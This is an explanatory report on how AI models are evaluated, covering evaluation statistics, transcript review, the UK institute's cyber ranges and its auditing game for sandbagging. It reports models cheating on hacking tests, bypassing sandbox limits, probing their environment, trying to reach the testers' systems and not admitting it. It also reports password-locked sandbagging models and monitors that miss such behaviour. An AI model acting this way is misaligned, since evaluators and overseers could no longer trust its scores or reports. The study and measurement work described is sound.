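According to METR (2026), a plain score is enough if the budget is reasonable and the score barely changes with spending. If extra spending brings high returns, the measure has to take it into account. Irregular does this by measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at very small budgets, because almost nothing succeeds, and rises again at very large ones, because hopeless runs continue for longer. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible estimate of what a criminal seeking profit would spend. A hostile state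 might pay far more for one success, so institutes that worry about states have to test at larger budgets.

Comparisons over time need the same token budget for every model. If testers raise the limit only for new models, some of the apparent progress will come from the extra tokens. If they keep every model at an old, low limit, they will miss part of what the new models can do. AISI now tests at several budgets, and is trying to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

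### How far chance can move a score

A model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Testers therefore repeat each task, but repeats give less information than they seem to.

In an invented test, a model attempts 50 tasks 10 times each and succeeds in half of the 500 runs. If every run were independent, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, would be √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500), or 2.2 percentage points. But runs of the same task tend to have the same result, because the model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others, so the tenth run of a task adds little information to the first nine.

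Statisticians express this resemblance as a correlation, which is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks and 1 if they always give the same result. If the correlation is 0.5, the 500 runs are worth only

500 ÷ (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 91 independent runs.

The standard error is then √(0.25 ÷ 91), or about 5.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is about 40% to 60%, whereas the naive calculation gives about 46% to 54%.

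Running each task 100 times would cost ten times as much, and the standard error would still be 5.0 points. Spreading the original 500 runs over 100 tasks would reduce it to 3.9 points. A tester with a fixed budget should usually add tasks before repeats, although good new tasks are expensive to write.

All this assumes that the 50 tasks represent a wider class, such as all break-ins of a certain kind. If a tester cares only about those 50 tasks, the choice of tasks is no longer a source of error, and the standard error falls to 1.6 points. Safety testers nearly always want to know about the wider class, since a real attacker won't choose targets from the benchmark.

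Ignoring the correlation can make two equally capable models look different. Suppose a second model scores 58% on a similar set of tasks, 8 points more than the first. That difference would easily pass the usual test for statistical significance with the naive standard errors, but with the correct ones it is about as large as chance alone would typically produce. If both models do the same tasks, comparing them task by task can recover some precision, because task difficulty is then the same for both.

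These mistakes occur in practice. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares statistical methods on a question benchmark and an agent benchmark. It finds that methods that ignore the grouping of runs give biased estimates and can suggest nonexistent differences between models. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated evaluations often vary more than simple coin-toss statistics predict, especially with agents.

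### One success in ten or ten in ten

Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of independent attempts at a hypothetical attack. Over ten attempts, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰) and about a six-in-a-million chance of succeeding every time (0.3¹⁰). The model is therefore a serious threat when used by an attacker who needs to get in only once, even though it is useless to a company that needs the job done every time.

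Testers need one measure for whether a model can succeed in repeated attempts and another for how reliably it succeeds. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, called pass@k, suits an attacker who can easily retry and can tell when an attempt has worked. The average success rate, or the chance of succeeding every time, suits questions about reliability. The reliability measures are also a better fit for an attacker who would be caught after the first failure.

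The 97% also depends on every attempt having the same 30% chance. Suppose instead that the model solves half of the tasks 60% of the time and the other half never. Its average is still 30%, but ten attempts produce at least one success on only about half of the tasks. A tester who calculates pass@10 from the overall average will exaggerate the danger from such a model. To avoid this, the tester has to calculate pass@10 for each task and then average the results.

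A result of zero successes needs similar care. If a model fails 50 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who could make a few hundred attempts would probably succeed. A report that a model could not do a task should therefore include the number of attempts.

### Correcting an autograder

An autograder is a model or program that scores another model's answers. McFadyen and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to mark two of their five benchmarks, because no program could check the answers. An autograder makes two kinds of mistake, which are measured by its sensitivity, the share of right answers it marks as right, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong.

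Consider an invented autograder with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity that reports a 40% success rate. If *p* is the true rate, the marker passes 90% of the right answers and, by mistake, 15% of the wrong ones:

0.40 = 0.90*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*)

Solving this gives a *p* of about 33%. If 100 out of 300 answers are right, the autograder passes 90 of those and 30 of the 200 wrong ones, for a total of 120, or 40%.

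The error gets worse when success is rare. This autograder would report a 15% success rate for a model that never succeeds. If the tester gives that model ten attempts at each task and counts the task as solved when at least one is marked a success, the model will seem to solve about 80% of tasks, provided the autograder's mistakes are independent. Marking must therefore be especially strict when a model gets repeated attempts. McFadyen and colleagues checked separately that unreliable marking did not explain their gains from repeated attempts on the two benchmarks.

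To correct a score in this way, testers estimate the autograder's error rates by having people mark a sample of the same answers. Estimates from a sample are uncertain, so the corrected score is uncertain too. If the specificity in the example were 80% instead of 85%, the true success rate would be 29%, and if it were 90%, the rate would be 38%. The autograder may also grade one model more leniently than another, so a single correction can be wrong for both.

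The Network suggests a related method called prediction-powered inference. The autograder marks every answer and people mark a random sample. The tester then takes the autograder's average for all the answers and adds the average difference in the sample (human mark minus autograder mark). *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package that makes corrections of this kind. According to the paper, testers in AI evaluation currently either report no uncertainty or run their statistics on the autograder's raw scores.

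### AISI's shared tools

AISI has released software for much of this work. According to AISI's *Blog*, it made its testing framework, Inspect, public in April 2024, with components for prompts, tools, long conversations and marking by a model. Inspect standardises how a tester connects these parts, sends requests to different models, handles errors and logs each run. Another team can then rerun a test without rebuilding it, or replace one part, such as the scaffold, and keep the rest.

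Two teams using Inspect can still get different scores if they choose different prompts or budgets. AISI and its partners in the Network found in joint tests that small changes in method can greatly affect the outcome. Inspect makes such differences easier to find because it logs the settings, but it doesn't show which choice is right.

AISI's *HiBayES* introduces a package for analysing the results with hierarchical Bayesian models, which group runs by task and tasks by subject. The formula for 50 tasks and 10 runs needs one correlation for the whole test, but a hierarchical model can estimate the variation at each level and separate it from the effects of things the tester changed, such as the scaffold or the reasoning effort.

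It does this partly by using results from some tasks to estimate success rates on others. Suppose a model fails a task in all three runs, but its success rate on similar tasks is typically 60%. Taken alone, the three runs suggest a success rate of zero. The hierarchical model moves the estimate towards 60%, and moves it further if similar tasks have very similar success rates. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that, on its agent benchmark, this approach gave estimates of the effect of reasoning effort that were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a common alternative. The result still depends on the analyst's assumptions about how the tasks are related, and no statistical method can make up for a test's lack of construct validity.

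AISI's framework for autograders applies the same kind of statistics to marking. The analyst treats each mark as the combined result of several influences, such as the model that wrote the answer and the person or program that marked it. One analysis can then estimate both how well the models did and how much too harsh or generous the autograder is. This improves on the simple correction, which assumes the same error rates everywhere. But the analysis still needs some human marks as a standard, and those may be wrong too.

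The third tool, optstop, determines when a test has enough runs. Most testers fix the number in advance and repeat every task equally often. Optstop, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), instead uses each new batch of results to calculate a credible interval, the range that probably contains the true score. It does this for individual tasks and for groups of tasks, and stops testing a task or group when its interval is narrow enough (5 percentage points wide in the published tests). It can also stop when the interval has almost stopped shrinking, because more runs would add little. The result may then still be imprecise, so the tester should report the interval.

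Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions or writing tasks and 10 repeats. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full tests' scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. However, none of the settings involved agents, whose runs cost the most, and some used models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten repeats per task also left many runs to cut, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that the savings may be smaller in a leaner test.

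Stopping early is riskiest when success is rare. A model that succeeds on 1% of independent attempts has about a 60% chance of failing all of the first 50, and a poorly designed rule would end the test there, wrongly suggesting that the model can't do the task. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore requires an interval five times narrower than usual before stopping. The lowest score in the nine settings was about 5%, so they did not test this safeguard, but Pilditch checked it in a separate analysis. An institute looking for a rare but dangerous ability can first try the tool in "shadow mode", which completes every planned run and records where optstop would have stopped.

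## Checking whether the model cheated, recognised the test or held back

The statistics for a test count every pass as a real success and every failure as an honest attempt, but a model's behaviour can make either assumption false. Cheating, which means reaching the marked result by a method the task does not allow, raises a capability score. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, lowers it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Awareness alone does not change the result, but an aware model may behave better than it would elsewhere, which makes a propensity evaluation too reassuring.

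Cheating is the easiest of the three to find because it requires actions, which appear in the transcript, the full record of a run. Awareness of being tested shows only if the model mentions it. Sandbagging, or deliberately holding back, may leave no sign except a low score, and low scores also result when testers fail to draw out the model's full ability.

### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, covers tasks in which a model must hack a simulated computer system to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. Each task has rules about what the model may attack and how. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks those rules or goes outside the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, so it includes cases where the model misunderstood the rules.

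AISI used a language model as a monitor to read the record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning, and label both individual actions and whole runs. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how much cheating the monitor missed, AISI tried it on examples that staff had found by hand. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five models 475 times each, without prompting any of them to cheat.

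The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating attempts in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 are only about six runs apart, so small gaps in the ranking mean little. OpenAI's models mostly attacked systems outside the task or searched the internet for solutions, while Anthropic's tended to bypass the restrictions of their test environment.

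AISI found that more capable models did not cheat more often, and concluded that the details of training strongly affect this behaviour. A sample of five models from two companies is weak evidence for a general rule, but it counts against the idea that models cheat simply because they are more capable.

The rates count attempts, so they don't measure how much cheating would have raised the scores. For GPT-5.4, the detected attempts could have added at most about 14 percentage points, and less if some attempts failed or the model would have solved the task anyway. AISI staff review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. As far as AISI knows, no published score is the result of undetected cheating, but it can't be sure because reviewers could have missed some.

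Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the record of what it did. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' written reasoning helped only somewhat. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

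In one case, AISI misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI's *Incident Report* describes another test in which agents took action against real people and organisations. An unsolvable task can be used to check scores, since any pass must come from cheating or a marking error.

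### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers who catch a model cheating still have to decide how to score the run. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating than it had in any other public model tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

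| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly the same as the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

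An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. A model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 4 honestly, fails 8 and cheats on 8. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the tester drops those attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon magnifies the difference, because it comes from a curve fitted to the success rates at different task lengths. If the model still passes more than half of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where the tester has no data.

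METR's usual rule understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills it did not show. Leaving the attempts out can also overstate its ability, because a model may cheat most on the tasks where it is stuck. In METR's case, leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

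METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so it relied partly on the developer's own evidence. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the post, although METR says their review did not change any of its conclusions.

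METR found the model's cheating reassuring in one respect. Since OpenAI had detected and reported such open misbehaviour, it would probably also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. A lack of visible misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret, and METR accepts that an ordinary test before release cannot determine whether a model is behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour unless the testers have deep access to the developer's internal systems.

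METR thinks that prompts and instructions also influence how often a model cheats, so the score on a test with vague rules partly reflects that vagueness. Testers should state plainly what a model may not do. When cheating is common, they should also publish the score under more than one counting rule, as METR did.

### What recognising a test implies

Testers can accidentally reveal to a model that it is being tested. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only later.

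In April 2026 AISI reported on what an agent could learn about its environment. Its staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment on AISI's research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. The experiment shows that the sandbox contained clues a capable agent could find, but it is weaker evidence about whether models look for such clues during an ordinary task, or what they would do with them.

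During an experimental OpenAI training run, the measured rate of test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Rates based on a model's written reasoning are hard to interpret, because they can rise when the model recognises more tests or when it merely mentions its suspicions more often.

When a model recognises a test, the reason is often just that the task looks like an exercise. A model asked to find a hidden flag has good reason to think so, and it may still do its best. Recognition can distort a capability score if the model then holds back, and a propensity score if the model then behaves better than it otherwise would. If a model refuses criminal requests only when they look like test questions, for example, its measured refusal rate will be too high.

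Testers therefore have to look at behaviour to find out whether awareness matters. They can give a model the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. If it behaves differently, the score from the obvious test will be a bad guide to ordinary use. If it behaves the same, awareness probably didn't affect the result, unless the model recognised both versions as tests.

*White Box Control at UK AISI* describes a search through records of the institute's past tests, covering many models and tasks. Staff found some evaluation awareness and some "soft" refusals but no evidence of sandbagging. However, they were looking for overt signs, and AISI's next experiment showed that a model can sandbag while revealing very little.

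### The auditing game

A model could sandbag to avoid restrictions, but it could also sandbag because of how its developer trained it. The developer might try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it, or might deliberately train the model to fail safety tests. AISI wanted to know whether testers could tell such a model from a weak one.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team from AISI and the research group FAR.AI prepared five models for a blue team to investigate. The red team had trained two of them, called Cedar and Oak, to underperform unless the input contained a password. The password didn't help with the tasks, so a better score with it showed that the model already had the ability. Cedar held back on many tests, and Oak only on hacking tasks. When they held back, both imitated a real, weaker model.

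The three other models (Baobab, Maple and Yew) were benign, but two had odd habits meant to mislead the blue team. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The blue team knew none of this. It had 160 person-hours and one weak model it could trust for comparison. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to every benign model.

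The blue team lost badly, judging only Oak correctly out of the five models. It suspected all three benign models and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In a second phase, it had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It then caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but wrongly lowered its suspicion of Oak. It got two out of five right, about as many as random guessing would.

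Taylor and colleagues assessed ten methods, three of which (with an asterisk below) they tried only after the blue team had learned the answers.

| Method | What the testers do | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Look for strange mistakes in the records | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and raised many false alarms |
| Prompting | Try many prompts and look for a jump in the score | Unreliable, because irrelevant prompts also raised benign models' scores |
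| User persona attacks | Have the model write the user's side of a conversation, in case it reveals something | Sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more than benign models did |
| Deception probes | Look for internal activity associated with dishonesty | Pointed to Cedar, but odd habits caused false alarms |
| Sandbagging probes* | Look for internal activity associated with sandbagging | About as useful as deception probes |
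| Fuzzing* | Add noise to the internal activity and see if the score rises | Ambiguous, with false alarms |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Break the internal activity into features that people can interpret | Promising, but possibly not enough to win |
| On-distribution training | Train the model on a correct answer from the same test | Restored both sandbaggers' full performance, but also raised some benign scores |
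| Cross-distribution training | Train it on a different test | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Anti-refusal training | Train it to stop refusing | Drew nothing out of the sandbaggers |

One false alarm was Yew, a copy of the model that the blue team trusted, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The blue team expected a larger model to do better, so it put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. In another false alarm, an automated reviewer thought Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test was suspiciously close to half.

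On-distribution training was the most effective method. A single worked answer from a stronger model restored Cedar's ability. This training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by about 35 points, but the blue team ran out of time to try it. Oak's password raised that score by only 13 points, so most of the gain from training would not have come from undoing the sandbagging. Training also raised Baobab's score on the science test by 10 points, although Baobab was not sandbagging. After training, most models scored nearly full marks at noughts and crosses, because the computer opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

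AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* therefore recommends the method more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Testers who only want to know what the model can do may not care whether training stopped it hiding an ability or taught it a new one. But a developer also needs to know whether its model was deceiving people, since it may be doing so elsewhere. The method also requires permission to train the model, which outside testers often lack, and a correct answer to train it on, which may not exist for an open-ended research task.

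False alarms matter more when sandbagging is rare. Suppose one model in 50 sandbags, and a method catches 90% of sandbaggers but flags 20% of benign models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 18 of the 20 sandbaggers and 196 of the 980 benign models, so only about one in twelve flagged models would be a sandbagger. These rates are invented, because one blue team and ten test models, five of them from an easier practice game, are too few to estimate real ones. In the practice game, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

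The game may make detection look harder than it is, because the red team trained its models directly to underperform. Those models had no need to reason about underperforming, whereas a model that planned its own sandbagging might reveal the plan in what it writes. The game may also make detection look easier than it is, because a password-locked model may recover its ability more easily after training than one that actively resists. Both sandbaggers also came from the same original model, Llama 3.3 70B. The results are a reason to distrust a transcript that shows no sign of sandbagging, but they don't show how often real models sandbag.

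### Reading the transcripts

Reading transcripts remains the main way to check for cheating, refusals and broken tools. A set of agent tests can generate thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. CAISI had tested too many models on too many benchmarks to read every transcript by hand, so it used language models to help search for cheating.

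Dubois and colleagues, who come from AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations, set out a method using Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for searching and labelling transcripts. Testers begin by reading a sample. Some of it should be random, but certain runs deserve special attention:

- passes with suspiciously few steps, which may indicate a shortcut
- runs that ended in an error or at the token limit
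- hard tasks that a model solved although it failed easier ones
- tasks with very different results from one attempt to the next

They then search all the transcripts for signs of what they found. In the worked example from Dubois and colleagues, a model had scored unexpectedly low on hacking tasks. The researchers read a few runs and saw that it sometimes declined a step as too dangerous or gave up halfway. They searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which turned up a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. Keyword searches work better for fixed phrases such as "command not found", which shows that a tool is missing.

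For behaviour without a fixed vocabulary, testers have a language model classify the transcripts. They need to specify exactly what it should look for and whether it should judge single messages or whole runs. An "other" category with room for an explanation helps them discover unexpected problems. They can also have several models judge the same transcripts and look closely at those where the models disagree.

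People then have to check the classifier's labels against the transcripts. They should read runs it passed as well as those it flagged, because the flagged runs alone reveal false alarms but not misses. If they find cheating, the testers can fix the task and run it again, or report how they scored the affected runs.

Very long runs are harder to check. In October 2026 AISI released Transect, a package built on Inspect Scout that puts an agent's actions, token use, helper agents and behaviour labels on a single timeline (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, *Transect*, 2026). A reviewer can click through from a label to the passage behind it. The paper's example is a test of AI research that generated almost 13 million tokens. The timeline shows, as a final score would not, that the agents spent most of their effort on operational work and writing up, and made little sustained effort to come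 up with hypotheses.

An analyst who can keep rewording the classifier's instructions may stop when the labels support the answer they expected. Transect addresses this by saving the task description and the list of behaviours in a reusable file, so another team can apply the same definitions to the same transcripts. The labels can still be wrong, and AISI's *Transect* (2026) tells reviewers to inspect the supporting passages themselves.

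AISI warned in its July study that faster release cycles could leave outside evaluators without enough time for this checking. The checking is also likely to get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, AISI, December 2026) reports that models are becoming harder to monitor.

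## How the UK institute measured cyber ability from 2023 to 2026

AISI has tested how well models can attack computer systems since 2023. It began with questions to chatbots, moved on to short hacking tasks and then built simulated company networks, because the tests kept becoming too easy for the best models.

### The graded tasks

Each task in AISI's "narrow" cyber suite tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. The easiest tasks are suited to a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks require one to three years in cybersecurity, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks at least ten.

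According to UK AISI, the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023 and on 50% in 2025, the year a model first completed an expert task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026 Anthropic's model succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

These percentages are imprecise. Only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI keeps for comparisons over time are at expert level, so solving one more would raise the expert-level score by 12.5 percentage points. In the Mythos tests, AISI also allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on the harder tasks and 2.5 million on the easier ones. Some earlier scores were probably too low. In 2025, two weeks of work on prompts and tools raised one model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points.

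Even exact scores on short tasks would be a poor guide to a real attack, which can take dozens of steps across many computers. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets one try at each. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete the whole attack about 19% of the time, while one that succeeds 99% of the time would complete it about 72% of the time. Testers could barely distinguish the two models on short tasks. The example is simplified, since real models can retry a failed step, but it shows why AISI needed longer tests.

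### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's longer tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for trying out attacks. In results from 2025, models found the easiest of three flags more and more often but rarely found the other two.

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps. It starts with the intruder already inside the network and ends with control of all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Nobody defended the network in either range, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

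AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, which cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It tested Mythos Preview twice, because Anthropic supplied a newer version of the model after the first results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the later figures.

| Model | Range | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
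| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure doesn't show how skilled it is with industrial equipment. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that GPT-5.5's success showed the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

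### What ten runs can show

The intervals in the table are not AISI's. They come from Wilson's formula, which works better with few runs than the usual "plus or minus" calculation. For a measured success rate *p* in *n* runs, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With three successes in ten runs, this gives 0.36 ± 0.25, or 11% to 60%. The usual formula would give a model with no successes an interval of exactly zero to zero.

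The intervals for three and six successes overlap a great deal, but that doesn't settle whether two models differ. Fisher's exact test compares them directly. The two versions of Mythos Preview had nine successes in 20 runs of The Last Ones. If the versions were equally good, those successes would split six to three or more unevenly, in either direction, about 37% of the time by chance (*p* ≈ 0.37). So these runs alone do not show that the newer version is better. The same calculation applies to the newer version and GPT-5.5.

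AISI would need nearly 50 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%. At $85 a run, that would cost roughly $4,000 per model, which AISI could afford, but time with an unreleased model may be harder to get.

AISI also counted how many steps each model completed, which gives more information than success or failure. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. This difference supports the claim that Mythos Preview was stronger, although some steps are much harder than others. A single success was enough to show that a model could complete the attack, which none had done before April 2026. But all ten runs used the same network, so the intervals don't account for how results might differ on another one.

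### How fast the ability grew

AISI estimates the pace of progress from its narrow suite. It measures task length by the time an expert needs, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or growth of about 5.9 times a year. The earlier estimate included models from early 2023 and used experts' guesses for task lengths. The newer one starts in late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared, and uses measured human times for more than a third of the tasks. Some of the difference may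 therefore come from the method, although AISI considers the acceleration real.

Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the 4.7-month figure does not depend on a single release. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software tasks. Because those tests use different tasks and cover a broader skill, the agreement is more reassuring than another analysis of AISI's own data would be.

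The bigger problem is the suite, which has only six tasks that take a human eight hours or more. The longest takes 12 hours, and few people have been timed on any of the six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Both models were well above the trend, but AISI had no tasks long enough to find where they start to fail, and it could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI keeps the low token limit because it could not calculate the lengths without it.

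Others tend to leave out these conditions when they repeat the figure. In April 2026, techUK told companies in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every 4 months. AISI's estimate concerned the length of narrow tasks under a fixed budget, and doubling that length does not mean that attackers do twice as much damage.

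### How far behind open-weight models are

The pace matters to defenders partly because anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer can't see. The delay before such models match the best closed ones gives defenders time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this delay at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

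AISI got this figure by matching each open model to the closed model that performed most like it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, a lag of five months. But on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models for cyber attacks even then. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months, outside the range in AISI's headline.

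AISI found a similar pattern in outside data from 2025 on general ability. Open models were about four months behind on a collection of benchmarks and up to eight months behind on METR's longer tasks. The gap may be wider on longer tasks because developers tuned the open models for well-known benchmarks, or because the models are worse at keeping a long plan going. AISI gives more weight to the narrow tasks because it has many more of them, but the ranges are closer to what an attacker would do.

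The open models were also cheaper. A full run on a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but more attempts would help only if some got past the step where the model usually stalls. AISI made no special effort to tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated their ability slightly.

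In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI made a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, another model whose developer had announced an open-weight release. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. This is consistent with the 4-to-7-month estimate, since a model can trail the current leaders and still match those of half a year earlier.

GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before the jump in April. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat that jump, so this evidence doesn't show how soon they will match Mythos Preview.

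### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the main change in design was to strengthen the protection and leave out the kind of route to the goal that AISI had deliberately put into The Last Ones.

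AISI spent five months building and securing the range with the American security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes separate zones for corporate work, administration and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and automatic protection on individual machines. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC found no complete route to the goal.

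The model began with no login details, on a machine connected to the network. It had to obtain a reusable credential for the main administrator account in the research zone. AISI told it the goal but gave no hints.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

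An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Counting it as a failure would hardly matter, since the Wilson interval for 11 successes in 12 runs is still 65% to 99%, compared with 76% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is also very unlikely to be luck. Even if AISI had given Sol only three attempts, chance alone would produce such a complete split between it and GPT-6.2 Astra about once in 450 times. Ten runs per model had left the ranking on The Last Ones uncertain, but a dozen are enough to distinguish a model that always succeeds from one that always fails.

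Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year and they were still too low. The people who build a test evidently can't judge reliably how long it will stay unsolved, so other expert estimates of difficulty also warrant some caution.

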